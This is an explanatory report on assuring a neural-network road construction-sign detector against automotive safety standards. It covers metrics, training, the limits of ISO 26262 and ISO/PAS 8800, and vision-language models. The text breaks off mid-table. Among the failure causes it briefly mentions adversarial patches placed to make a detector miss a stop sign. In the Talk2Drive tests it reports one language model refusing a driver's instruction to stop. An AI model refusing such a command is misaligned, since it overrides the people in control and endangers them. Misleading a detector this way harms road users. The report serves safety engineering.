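# Assuring a neural-network detector of road construction signs against automotive safety standards

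## The sign detector, the driving function and the safety standards

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that a product's remaining risk is acceptable. Carmakers have long done this for brakes, airbags and engine electronics. Automated driving makes it harder because many of the car's decisions now depend on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on example data. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) together cover such components in road vehicles: ISO 26262 on functional safety, ISO 21448 on the safety of the intended functionality and, since December 2024, ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence.

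A network that detects road construction signs is a good test of how these documents work in practice because it is simple to describe, yet its errors can cause a crash. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Germany developed the example with Simon Burton of the University of York. The institute's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety* describes a highway pilot, a feature that drives the car itself on motorways. The car switches automatic control on or off partly based on the traffic signs a neural network recognises. Construction signs matter because roadworks often lie outside the feature's operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. Lanes shift, old and new markings conflict, and people work a metre or two from the traffic.

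From here on, "the driving function" means the motorway feature, and "the detector" means the network that finds signs in camera images and classifies them by type.

### From camera frame to driving decision

The detector is one link in a chain. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lays out the whole chain for the British Standards Institution. The signs there are stop signs, but the steps carry over:

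1. **Camera frame.** A video camera delivers a stream of images. The same sign appears in many of them, larger and at a slightly different angle each time as the car approaches.
2. **Pre-processing.** Software evens out light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes the image. It can also reject a frame that is too dark or too noisy, or that shows dead pixels or other camera damage. A rejected frame can trigger a safe state elsewhere in the vehicle, so the network receives only frames of a known minimum quality.
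3. **Boxes.** For each object found, the detector outputs four numbers that fix the corners of a rectangle around it.
4. **Sign class.** Each box gets a label from the list of sign types that belong to the ODD. Hawkins separates boxes and labels for clarity; the network in the example, a "you only look once" (YOLO) model, produces both in a single pass.
5. **Tracking.** An object database combines detections from successive frames with data from other channels into a running estimate of what stands where. Its capacity is finite, so the software has to merge some entries and discard others.
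6. **Driving decision.** A decision component reads the database and chooses an action, which the actuators carry out. In the construction-sign case the choice is whether the driving function stays on, refuses to start or returns control to the driver.

Tracking gives the system several chances to detect each sign. For stop signs, Hawkins requires correct detection in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres of the vehicle. A car at 120 km/h covers 80 metres in 2.4 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second takes 72 images, so missing the sign in one of them hardly matters. But the extra chances help only to the extent that errors are independent from frame to frame, and many are not. A sign half hidden by a parked lorry, or of a type missing from the training data, may go undetected in all 72.

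### Missed, false and misplaced signs

If the detector misses a construction sign and nothing else in the car compensates, the driving function stays on where it is not approved to operate. Fraunhofer IKS treats this as the primary concern.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on a motorway-like road beside a real motorway, but the perception software places it on the motorway, so the car offers the feature and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits a vehicle or another object. This happens without anything breaking, because the system wrongly treats the car as inside its ODD. The same error occurs when it misses a construction sign.

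The opposite error is a false sign, where the detector reports roadworks that aren't there, perhaps because of a tree or an advertising board. The driving function then hands over to a driver who sees no reason for it, or slows down in fast traffic. Hawkins points out that a car stopping without cause raises the chance of a rear-end collision, and that unpredictable behaviour can provoke sudden overtaking by others. A detector that reported a construction sign in every frame would therefore never miss one, but it would still be unsafe and useless.

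Errors in locating a sign are easy to overlook, but on a complicated junction a sign's position tells drivers which road it applies to. Hawkins gives the example of a sign meant only for vehicles leaving the motorway. If the system places it over the through lanes, cars may brake abruptly. The opposite error can also occur with construction signs. If the system assigns a sign on the car's own carriageway to the exit beside it, the driving function stays on, and the effect is the same as a miss even though the detector identified the sign correctly.

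### Recall, precision, overlap and mAP

Engineers measure these errors with a few standard quantities. Recall is the share of signs actually present that the detector reports. Precision is the share of reported signs that are actually present. With TP for correct reports (true positives), FN for missed signs (false negatives) and FP for false reports (false positives):

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

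The tester also needs a rule for how well the predicted box must fit for a report to count as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the true box and the predicted box share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a true box measures 40 by 40 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The report counts as correct under a threshold of 0.5, but under a threshold of 0.75 it counts as two errors, a false report and a missed sign.

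In a small example, a test set contains five construction signs. The detector returns five boxes, each with a confidence score, and the tester ranks them by score. The IoU threshold is 0.5.

| Rank | Confidence | What the box contains | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | construction sign | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | construction sign | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | advertising board | 0.67 | 0.40 |
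| 4 | 0.60 | construction sign, box shifted (IoU 0.6) | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.40 | construction sign | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the car acts on every box, recall and precision are both 80%. If it ignores boxes with a confidence below 0.5, recall drops to 60% and precision to 75%. Average precision summarizes the table in one number. In the simplest version, the tester adds up the precision at each correct box and divides by the number of signs present: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.80) / 5 = 0.71. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all sign classes. If speed-limit signs in the same test scored 0.93, the mAP for the two classes would be 0.82, which is respectable even though the result for construction signs is weak. At the stricter IoU threshold of 0.75, the shifted box no longer counts as correct, so average precision for construction signs drops from 0.71 to 0.52 even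 though the network is the same.

Hawkins combines the three requirements on missed, false and misplaced signs into a single requirement of at least 0.90 mAP for stop signs. Hawkins acknowledges a drawback, which is that the position requirement is stated in metres ("within 1.2 metres") whereas IoU compares rectangles in an image. Somebody therefore has to calculate distances from the video and show that a box too far off in metres also fails on IoU. Average precision also summarises performance over all confidence cut-offs, but a car on the road uses only one, so two detectors with the same mAP can miss different numbers of construction signs at that cut-off.

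Fraunhofer IKS reports only recall for the construction-sign class, where the network recognised 470 of 480 examples, or 98%. The network is a classifier, so this score measures how well it names signs and not how often the system finds them in a full camera frame. A recall of 95% also means different things when counted per frame, per sign or per kilometre of roadworks, and only the last two come close to what a passenger cares about.

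### How training fixes the network's behaviour

A neural network for images is a long chain of multiplications and additions containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, its output is meaningless. Training software feeds it an image for which people have already drawn the boxes and written the labels. A loss function then measures the difference between the network's output and the human labels as a single number. The software calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that number, and applies the changes. After many repetitions, the outputs mostly match the labels.

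Written as a formula, training looks for the weights *w* that minimise

(1/n) · Σ L(f_w(x_i), y_i)

where x_i is one of n training images, y_i its label, f_w the network with weights w, and L the loss. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, compare this "risk" with the safety engineer's, which is typically the product of exposure (how often a situation occurs) and severity (how bad the outcome is). Exposure enters the formula through the data, since common situations supply more images. Severity does not enter at all unless somebody puts it there. With a standard loss function every image weighs the same, so a missed construction sign at 120 km/h costs the network no more than a missed parking sign. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car supplier Bosch, name two remedies: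 give the dangerous cases extra weight in the loss, or include more of them in the training data.

People still make many decisions during development, though none of these is a rule such as "a red-bordered triangle with a digging figure means roadworks". In Hawkins's example, the developers started with a network from the perception system of an autonomous truck, so that training began with useful weights. They applied mix-up, a technique that blends pairs of training images, and varied the size of the weight adjustments during training. They produced many candidate networks, kept those that met the requirements on internal test data, and chose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. A development log records these choices and the reasons for them.

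Nobody writes such a rule and checks the network against it, because the network's input is pixels, and nobody can specify in pixels what a construction sign looks like under every light, angle and layer of dirt. The number of possible one-megapixel colour images has more than seven million digits. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that any description of the ODD has to stay coarse (weather, road type, traffic participants) and that the data must supply the unspecified detail. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, describe most trained models as largely opaque, so an assessor cannot establish by inspection whether the model meets its safety requirements. This rules out many traditional methods, which rely on an engineer reading the code and comparing it with a requirement.

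### What each standard covers

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. It distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a broken memory cell, from systematic failures, such as a programming mistake in every car of the series. In both cases the system departs from its intended behaviour, which the standard assumes is safe.

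This assumption does not hold for a car that depends on cameras, because the car can overlook a sign even when every part works as built. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses of specification or performance that can lead to unsafe output although nothing is broken. ISO's examples are a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly and an algorithm that copes badly with varying sensor input, and it notes that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. An overview table in the introduction explicitly assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448.

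ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), builds on both. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a type of document that ISO can issue with less consensus than a full International Standard needs. This one adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and extends the concepts of ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. It leaves out hazard analysis, which stays with the vehicle-level work under the two older standards, so a manufacturer cannot use it alone. It also leaves out detailed product requirements, such as a required recall for a sign detector, because ISO considers the applications too varied and the technology too fast-moving. Instead, it concentrates on how to build a safety argument for each project. According to ISO's catalogue page, it covers machine learning in general and does not go into the details of particular methods such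 as deep neural networks.

How many of the three standards apply depends on the component. Skoglund and colleagues consider ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for a network that estimates the charge of an electric car's battery. ISO 21448 also applies when a component uses complex sensors such as cameras, so the sign detector needs all three.

### From insufficiency to hazard

ISO 21448 includes a model of cause and effect, which Abrecht and colleagues apply to neural networks. A functional insufficiency in the network has no effect until a triggering condition, meaning some circumstance of the driving scenario, makes it produce a wrong output, which they call an output insufficiency. This may lead to hazardous vehicle behaviour.

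One of their examples is a road sign that orders drivers to stop and resembles nothing in the training data. The network fails to recognise the sign, and the car does not stop. The gap in the training data is the source of the insufficiency, and the unfamiliar sign is the trigger. If the network instead mistakes the sign for a different one that also means "stop", the output is wrong but no hazard follows. Likewise, a detector that confuses two types of construction sign does no harm if both switch the driving function off, but one that labels a construction sign as a general danger warning may leave the function on. This account also covers false detections. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.

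The model helps teams choose remedies. Abrecht and colleagues also describe a stop sign that the network misses because someone has placed an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead it, in the scene. The network's output looks the same as for the unfamiliar sign, but the remedies differ. Monitoring for unfamiliar input may help with new signs, while the patch calls for training on manipulated images or for a second type of sensor. A team that records only "sign missed" cannot tell which remedy it needs.

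### Four errors of the detector

The division of labour becomes clearer with four ways in which the same construction sign can go unreported.

| Error | Kind of cause | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A memory fault alters one of the network's weights | Random hardware fault | ISO 26262, adapted by ISO/PAS 8800 for AI components |
| A coding bug in pre-processing swaps the red and blue colour channels | Systematic software fault | ISO 26262 |
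| The detector misses a sign in fog | Performance insufficiency, with fog as the trigger | ISO 21448, extended by ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The training data contain no sign of this type | Insufficiency of specification or performance, with the sign as the trigger | ISO 21448, extended by ISO/PAS 8800, in particular its clause on data |

The memory fault is a familiar problem with known remedies, such as error-correcting memory. Hawkins sets hardware faults aside, assuming that other work addresses them, and lists the corresponding requirement of ISO/PAS 8800, which refers the developer to ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and "classic" systematic faults.

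The coding bug is in the pre-processing, where swapped color channels turn the sign into a blue-bordered triangle, which the network then processes as it was trained to. ISO/PAS 8800 counts pre-processing as part of the AI system, but Skoglund and colleagues place any pre-processing component that uses no AI under ISO 26262. A reviewer can find the swapped channels by reading that code.

In fog, the detector can miss a sign because the image contains too little contrast, even though the network works as trained and the camera works as built. The developers can add foggy images to the training data, add another sensor, have the pre-processing reject low-contrast frames, or exclude dense fog from the ODD.

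The missing sign type is hard to classify. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft that preceded the published standard, gives nearly the same case as an example of an insufficiency of specification, in which a system cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps. But if the specification did list the sign and somebody forgot to collect pictures of it, that is a human error during development, present in every car sold, and it looks very much like a systematic fault. ISO acknowledges in the 2022 edition that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because functional insufficiencies require different measures from those in ISO 26262. Classifying errors more by how they are addressed than by what they are works tolerably well as long as one team looks at all the categories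 together, but badly if they are split between two teams and each assumes that an error belongs to the other.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm use a worked example to show how an error can be missed between the standards. In their hazard analysis under ISO 26262, wrong activation of the hands-off feature was graded "quality management", which is below the lowest Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), partly because the driver remains responsible for the car. Many developers would then treat the perception software behind the feature as irrelevant to safety. Under ISO 21448, the same event, with the same ratings for severity and for how well a driver could control it, required an assessment of the residual risk. The example assumes that this risk was too high, but it does establish that a low grade under ISO 26262 is no basis for judging insufficiencies. A sign detector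 could easily receive such a grade if the driver is supposed to watch the road.

### The ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle in outline

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the team responsible for the whole vehicle function first assigns safety requirements to the AI system. The AI developers refine these into testable requirements and define the range of inputs for which the requirements must hold. They select a type of network and any protective measures around it, specify and check the data, train the network, and verify it against the requirements. They then validate the AI system inside the larger system, analyse the causes of errors, and plan post-release monitoring. The safety argument, a structured set of claims, reasons and evidence, is developed throughout this process.

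The process is iterative. Hawkins states that if the detector meets its requirements for only part of the input range, such as every condition except dense fog, the developers must report this to the team above them. That team can then restrict the permitted operating conditions or add a different kind of sensor or algorithm, which Skoglund and colleagues list among the ways to make an AI requirement achievable. Abbaspour and colleagues note that an AI system modified after release needs new approval before it goes back into operation.

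### Revisions under way in 2026

All three documents are under revision, and no replacement had been published by early December 2026. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. It has dropped an earlier plan for a two-part specification and, on 7 October, registered two projects for full International Standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to define the vocabulary and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to contain general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle, independent of any particular technology. Later parts may cover specific methods such as machine learning. Work began in June on a companion report with worked examples, which DIN, the German standards body, lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

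A second edition of ISO 21448 is in working draft, and ISO opened a study of the draft on 3 July 2026. The third edition of ISO 26262 is also still in working drafts; the comment period for its vocabulary, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, closed on 3 March. The certification company UL predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024) that the new edition would arrive sometime in 2027 and include updates for artificial intelligence. That date now looks optimistic, given how many drafting stages remain. For now, a team building a sign detector works with the 2018, 2022 and 2024 editions. Requirements specific to trained networks are probably the furthest away, since they depend on parts of the new AI series that come after the first two.

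## Where the software rules of ISO 26262 do not fit a trained network

Part 6 of ISO 26262 governs how a company develops safety-related software for cars. Engineers turn safety requirements into an architecture and then divide it into units, the smallest pieces of code they can test separately. They then test the units, their combinations and finally the complete software. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the standard requires specifications and test evidence for individual software components as well as for the system. The detector is such a component, so Part 6 formally applies to it.

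*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) assesses how far all 83 methods listed in Part 6, from naming conventions to integration tests, apply to machine learning in practice. It uses the 2011 edition, which ISO has since replaced, so its exact counts apply only to that edition. Its account of the reasoning behind Part 6 still holds: the remaining risk from software failures is acceptable if a team develops the software with enough rigour, and the ASIL determines how much is enough. For each ASIL, the standard highly recommends a method, recommends it, or makes no recommendation.

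### How many methods still work

Most of the trouble arises because nobody can write a complete specification of what a trained network should do or interpret its weights. Salay and Czarnecki estimated the effect of each problem separately by calculating the share of the standard's methods that would still work. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the result over the four ASILs.

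| Situation | Verification methods that still work | Testing methods that still work |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

The detector has both problems, and the study does not score that combination. The share of methods that still apply to the detector can be no higher than the lower figure in each column, which is about a quarter for verification methods, such as reviews and code analysis, and half for testing methods.

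Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined the standard's 34 methods for single units of code. They found that about 40% had no counterpart in machine learning and that the rest could be used directly or after adaptation. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) summarised this work in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, but put the usable share at 70%. More importantly, they object that such counts do not measure how well the usable methods find the faults peculiar to trained networks.

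### Specification and traceability

When a programmer writes the rule that ends automated driving if a construction sign is within a certain distance, a reviewer can compare the code with the requirement and find missing or unrequested cases. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) cites the clause of Part 6 that requires teams to trace software safety requirements to the software architecture. An assessor can then follow a requirement to the code that implements it and spot code that has no requirement.

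In the detector, the requirement "report construction signs" can be traced only to the network as a whole. The network has millions of weights, which also recognise speed limits, and no subset of them is dedicated to construction signs. Even if somebody identified such a subset, Salay and colleagues point out that retraining on slightly different data can rearrange the internal structure arbitrarily. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) concludes more generally from this literature that engineers cannot fully verify perception because they cannot fully specify it.

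Salay and Czarnecki propose two substitutes that work together. One is a set of requirements for the training and test data. The other is the strongest partial specification the team can write, meaning a rule that every correct output must obey even though it does not determine the output. A useful kind of rule describes how the output should respond to a change in the image:

F(g(I)) = g′(F(I))

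Here I is the image, F the detector, g a change to the image and g′ the matching change to the output. If g moves the image ten pixels to the right, g′ moves the predicted box the same distance. If g adds light snow, g′ leaves the output unchanged, because the sign is still there. A team can check such rules on any number of images without labelling them. However, a detector that never reports the sign, with or without snow, also satisfies the snow rule.

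Rules about the sign itself face what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. "A construction sign has a red border" does not work as a specification, because nobody can define "red border" in pixels.

They would also add a decision gate before development starts, requiring a team to program any function it can specify completely rather than train a network for it. Sometimes a stricter requirement makes complete specification possible. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot be specified completely, but "detect all obstacles within 10 metres" can, and a program using radar or lidar (laser ranging) can meet it. A stricter requirement does not help with construction signs, because their meaning is printed on them and cannot be determined from the position and shape of the metal plate.

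### Design rules and code review

Part 6 contains ten design principles for units of code, including limited use of pointers, no recursion and no reuse of variable names. Each prevents a common kind of mistake. For example, if a programmer uses the name "distance" first for metres and later for pixels, somebody will eventually mix them up. Weights have no names or pointers, so a network passes these checks automatically and we learn nothing about it from the result.

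Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should state the purpose of each rule, such as making the implementation easier to understand, and let developers choose how to achieve it. Salay and Czarnecki turn this into a requirement to choose the most readable type of model that can do the job, and to justify any other choice in the safety argument. The requirement has little effect for camera images, because neural networks perform far better than more readable models.

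Code review is affected more, because a reviewer can find swapped colour channels in the pre-processing code but cannot judge a list of weights by reading it. The proposed substitute is to explain individual outputs, for example with a heat map of the image regions that contributed most. If the map highlights the flashing beacon of a works vehicle but not the sign beside it, the network has learned a shortcut that will fail where there is no vehicle. Salay and Czarnecki therefore want developers to check why each test passed or failed. They accept only explanations of the network's actual computation, and exclude systems that learn to produce plausible sentences about it.

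Formal verification, another candidate, uses software to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. It can prove only properties that have been specified, so it covers no more than the partial specification does. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki could cite only some early proposals for applying it to trained models. In 2025, Skoglund and colleagues still wrote that formal methods cannot establish whether most trained models meet their safety requirements.

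### Unit testing

The standard's testing methods apply better to a trained network, because a tester needs only inputs and outputs. An interface test confirms that the network accepts images of the right size, and a resource test measures its memory use and running time. Testers can also inject faults by changing weights at random and observing the output. This shows how a faulty memory chip affects the detector, but not how fog does. Salay and Czarnecki rule out comparing a design model with the code derived from it, but the same idea is useful when a team compresses the network to fit the car's processor. The team can run the original and compressed networks on the same images and compare the results.

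Test cases are hard to choose for a trained network. Part 6 recommends equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that the software should treat alike. For a rule that applies below 200 metres, a tester might try 150, 199, 200 and 250. A few values are enough because every distance below the limit takes the same path through the code. A team can sort sign images by distance, lighting and dirt, but two images from the same group can produce different answers, so one image can't represent the rest. The team therefore needs to test many images per group, and the result is an error rate instead of a pass or fail.

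Skoglund and colleagues list test methods that suit this situation. Statistical testing measures recall and precision with a confidence interval. Gradient-based search uses the network's gradients to find the changes to an image most likely to cause an error. In cross-validation, the team trains the network several times on different portions of the data and checks whether the results agree.

### Full code coverage from ten inputs

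Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have exercised, and Part 6 names three versions of it. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. The strictest, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For "hand over if the sign is a construction sign and it is closer than 200 metres", MC/DC takes three tests: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. If coverage of ordinary code is low, some of it has never run in testing and may contain an undetected mistake.

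The code that runs a neural network consists mostly of loops that multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. It performs the same operations whether the image shows a construction sign, a tree or nothing, so processing a single image can execute practically every line. The values of the weights determine how well the detector works, but a coverage tool treats them only as data.

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested each network with ten randomly chosen inputs. Code coverage was 100% for every network, but neuron coverage, the share of a network's small computing units (neurons) that the tests activate, never exceeded 34%. For one of three malware detectors it was only 10%.

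*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the network's version of statement coverage. A test usually counts as covering a neuron if it makes the neuron's value positive. This measure is better than code coverage but still weak. If three neurons can each be on or off, one image that activates the first and third and another that activates the second cover all three neurons but test only two of the eight possible combinations. Activation also does not show that the output was right. One complete test set in *DeepXplore*, again for malware, reached 100% neuron coverage, so a team can reach full coverage on this measure too and still have a detector that makes mistakes.

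Neuron coverage is more convincing as a way to search for errors. *DeepXplore* takes several networks trained for the same task and alters inputs until the networks disagree, while also trying to activate neurons not yet activated. At least one network must be wrong about each such input, so the method finds errors without hand labelling.

### Fault analysis

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a design could fail and trace the consequences. They might find that a function in the tracking software can return the box from an old frame, which puts the sign in the wrong place. They would learn almost nothing from analysing the network's weights this way, because no weight has a task of its own. Salay and colleagues note that every fault in a trained network has the same effect, a wrong output for some input.

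Faults in a trained network differ from those in ordinary code because they lie in the training set, the learning algorithm or the arrangement of the network's layers. Engineers therefore analyse how the team built the network instead, often starting from a failed test. In the procedure that Skoglund and colleagues describe, they estimate the risk from the failure, look for its cause in the requirements, the data or the model design, and choose a remedy that fits the cause. FMEA and fault trees remain useful for analysing development steps such as collecting or labelling images.

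### What ISO/PAS 8800 has adapted

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) finds that ISO 26262 does not explicitly mention deep neural networks. It rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on their weaknesses, though still incomplete. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a shift of attention from the implementation to the data and tools, which the clauses ISO published in 2024 reflect. The table pairs activities in Part 6 with their closest counterparts.

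| Activity in Part 6 | Closest counterpart in ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|
| Complete software specification | Refined AI safety requirements, a definition of the input space, and metrics with thresholds |
| Design rules and review of code | Selection of AI technologies and development measures; analysis, verification and validation of datasets |
| Unit testing | Testing of AI components, with its own list of methods |
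| Fault analysis | Classes of root causes, and safety analysis based on test results |

ISO's final draft of August 2024 also included an annex with a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning. About six pages of the annex tailor Part 6, much as Salay and Czarnecki had done. The annex is informative, which in ISO's usage means that it gives guidance but imposes no requirements. Project teams can therefore drop different methods from Part 6, and each must defend its choices in its own safety argument.

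### Systematic faults and measurable error rates

Even with new test methods, ISO 26262 would still set no permitted failure rate for software, because it treats every software fault as systematic, meaning a mistake that is gone for good once corrected. The standard sets numerical targets only for random hardware failures, since even carefully designed components wear out and break. At ASIL D, the target is for such failures to violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation.

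The detector fits neither category. In the Fraunhofer IKS example, it missed 10 of 480 construction signs. Salay and Czarnecki point out that Part 6 treats every failed test as serious at every ASIL, because developers can always correct ordinary software once they know which input it fails on. Taken literally, this requires the team to fix all ten misses before release, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. The team can add the ten images to the training data and retrain the network, which will then probably recognise them. However, the retrained network may miss other signs that the old one recognised, and the ten images no longer count as an independent test.

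One option is to treat the detector like hardware and give it a maximum error rate. Salay and Czarnecki take a similar approach, deriving the permitted rate from the safety requirement and its ASIL and relying on other parts of the system where the network cannot achieve it. But the analogy with hardware is imperfect. A memory chip that fails in one car usually still works in the next, whereas all cars of a series carry the same weights, so a sign that causes an error in one car will cause it in every car that sees the sign in the same way. Errors also cluster, for example in fog or at one badly placed sign. A measured error rate therefore holds only for the mix of conditions in the test, while a hardware failure rate depends much less on where people drive.

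ISO/PAS 8800 accepts error rates as evidence and has a clause on the role of numerical targets alongside qualitative arguments, but it does not supply the targets. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, the specification assumes that the acceptable risk for the vehicle has already been broken down into an error rate for the AI component. In the paper's view, the older standards do not provide this breakdown for Level 3 systems such as the highway pilot, which drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over.

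### The code, hardware and tools around the network

ISO 26262 is still relevant to the detector. Radlak and colleagues, all affiliated with the safety consultancy exida, argue that a machine-learning component is still a software module that exchanges data with other safety-related modules and runs on safety-related hardware. The camera driver, the tracking software and the handover logic are ordinary code, and all the methods of Part 6 work on them. Other parts of the standard cover the processor and memory, change control, and confidence in the software tools.

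Development tools matter more for a trained network than for conventional software. If a labelling program shifts every box by a few pixels, or the training software resizes images differently than the car does, the network learns the error and nobody can find it in the weights afterwards. ISO's 2024 draft has a full clause on development frameworks and tools.

Radlak and colleagues proposed fitting machine learning into the existing documents of ISO 26262, starting with the definition of the vehicle function, so that the industry would not need a new standard. They were largely right about the structure, since ISO did write a new document but built it on the old one. Their argument is weaker on the central question of whether the detector recognises enough construction signs, because a team can follow ISO 26262 faultlessly for everything around the network and still not know the answer.

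### Vision-language models for work zones

So far, the car maker or its supplier has chosen the training data. But researchers now propose using vision-language models for roadworks. Other companies have trained these large networks on images and text, much of it from the web. The models are attractive because they can interpret a whole scene, including arrangements of cones, vehicles and signs that no one listed beforehand.

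*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) combines a conventional YOLO detector with CLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. When the detector's confidence exceeds 0.45, the software uses CLIP to compare the image with the words "active construction site". The combined score gives the detector a weight of 60% and CLIP 40%. After smoothing over time, this score must reach 0.70 before the system reports that the car is in a work zone. On 490 video sequences, the system found 96.5% of the work zones, and 68.7% of its reports were correct.

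CLIP is meant to suppress false alarms, but it can also make the system miss a sign. If the detector is 80% confident and CLIP's score stays at 0.30, the combined score is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60, and the system reports nothing. CLIP therefore needs a safety argument as much as the detector does.

In *SAGE*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to help choose a path through roadworks. They started from a version of Qwen3-VL-4B that another research group had already adapted to work zones. That version returned only a path even when they instructed it to describe the lane closure first, so they trained it further. When the resulting model named the side of the road where the hazard lay, it was right 92.7% of the time, yet 2.25% of its paths ended on the hazard's side. A correct description of the scene therefore does not guarantee a correct path, which is a reason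 to doubt that a model's written explanations can replace code review. Liu and colleagues limit the effect of the model's errors by letting it influence only the choice among paths that a separate geometric program has calculated. If the model gives no usable answer, the geometric program alone determines the path.

The main difficulty for the safety argument is the origin of the model. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines large language models in vehicles. A car maker that buys such a model has no control over its data or training and little access to technical details. This makes the dataset clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 hard to apply, because the car maker does not know which construction signs were in the training data. Unless the developer discloses that data, the car maker cannot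 rule out that it included the car maker's own test images. ISO 26262 has a route for software that existed before the project, but it works best for a component with a clear specification and a record of similar use, both of which a general-purpose model lacks.

ISO/PAS 8800 addresses one concern specific to such models, value alignment, which broadly means that the system behaves as people intend. Feakins and colleagues find only a few short sections on it and consider the proposed measures incomplete. For example, "value specification" in practice means giving the model written instructions, a method that remains untested in safety-critical use. Reward modelling, or further training on judgements of the model's answers, needs large resources and is mostly a job for the original developer.

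Four language models were also tested in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns spoken commands into vehicle control. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some answers arrived in under a tenth of a second, but some of the models that do better at other tasks took many seconds. These results do not apply directly to reading signs, because the four models were interpreting speech and are older than today's leading models. But a system that reads signs must also answer quickly, since a car travelling at 120 km/h reaches a sign 80 metres away in 2.4 seconds.

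Further training on its own images gives the car maker back some control, but Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that such training, even on apparently harmless data, can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. A team that adds a thousand pictures of construction signs would therefore have to repeat its other safety tests, including those unrelated to signs.

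## From a road hazard to an error rate for the detector

ISO/PAS 8800 accepts a measured error rate as evidence but leaves each project to decide how low the rate has to be. That limit depends on what happens on the road when the detector fails. For example, a car may be driving itself along a motorway at 130 km/h while its driver reads messages on the centre screen. If the detector misses the sign that announces roadworks, the driving function stays on. When the lanes then shift left, the car follows an old marking towards a parked works vehicle.

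### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 rates this event by severity, controllability and exposure. The highest severity class, S3, covers life-threatening or fatal injuries, and a crash into a works vehicle at motorway speed clearly belongs there. Controllability measures how well the driver or other road users can still prevent the harm. Its worst class, C3, applies when fewer than nine in ten would manage. A driver who is reading has to look up, understand the scene and steer within a second or two, so C3 is hard to dispute. Exposure measures how often cars get into the situation, here the start of roadworks, regardless of how often the detector fails.

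A table in the standard turns the three classes into an ASIL. For severity S3 it gives:

| Exposure | How often the situation arises | ASIL if the driver is not watching (C3) | ASIL if almost every driver would cope (C1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Less than once a year for most drivers | A | None (quality management) |
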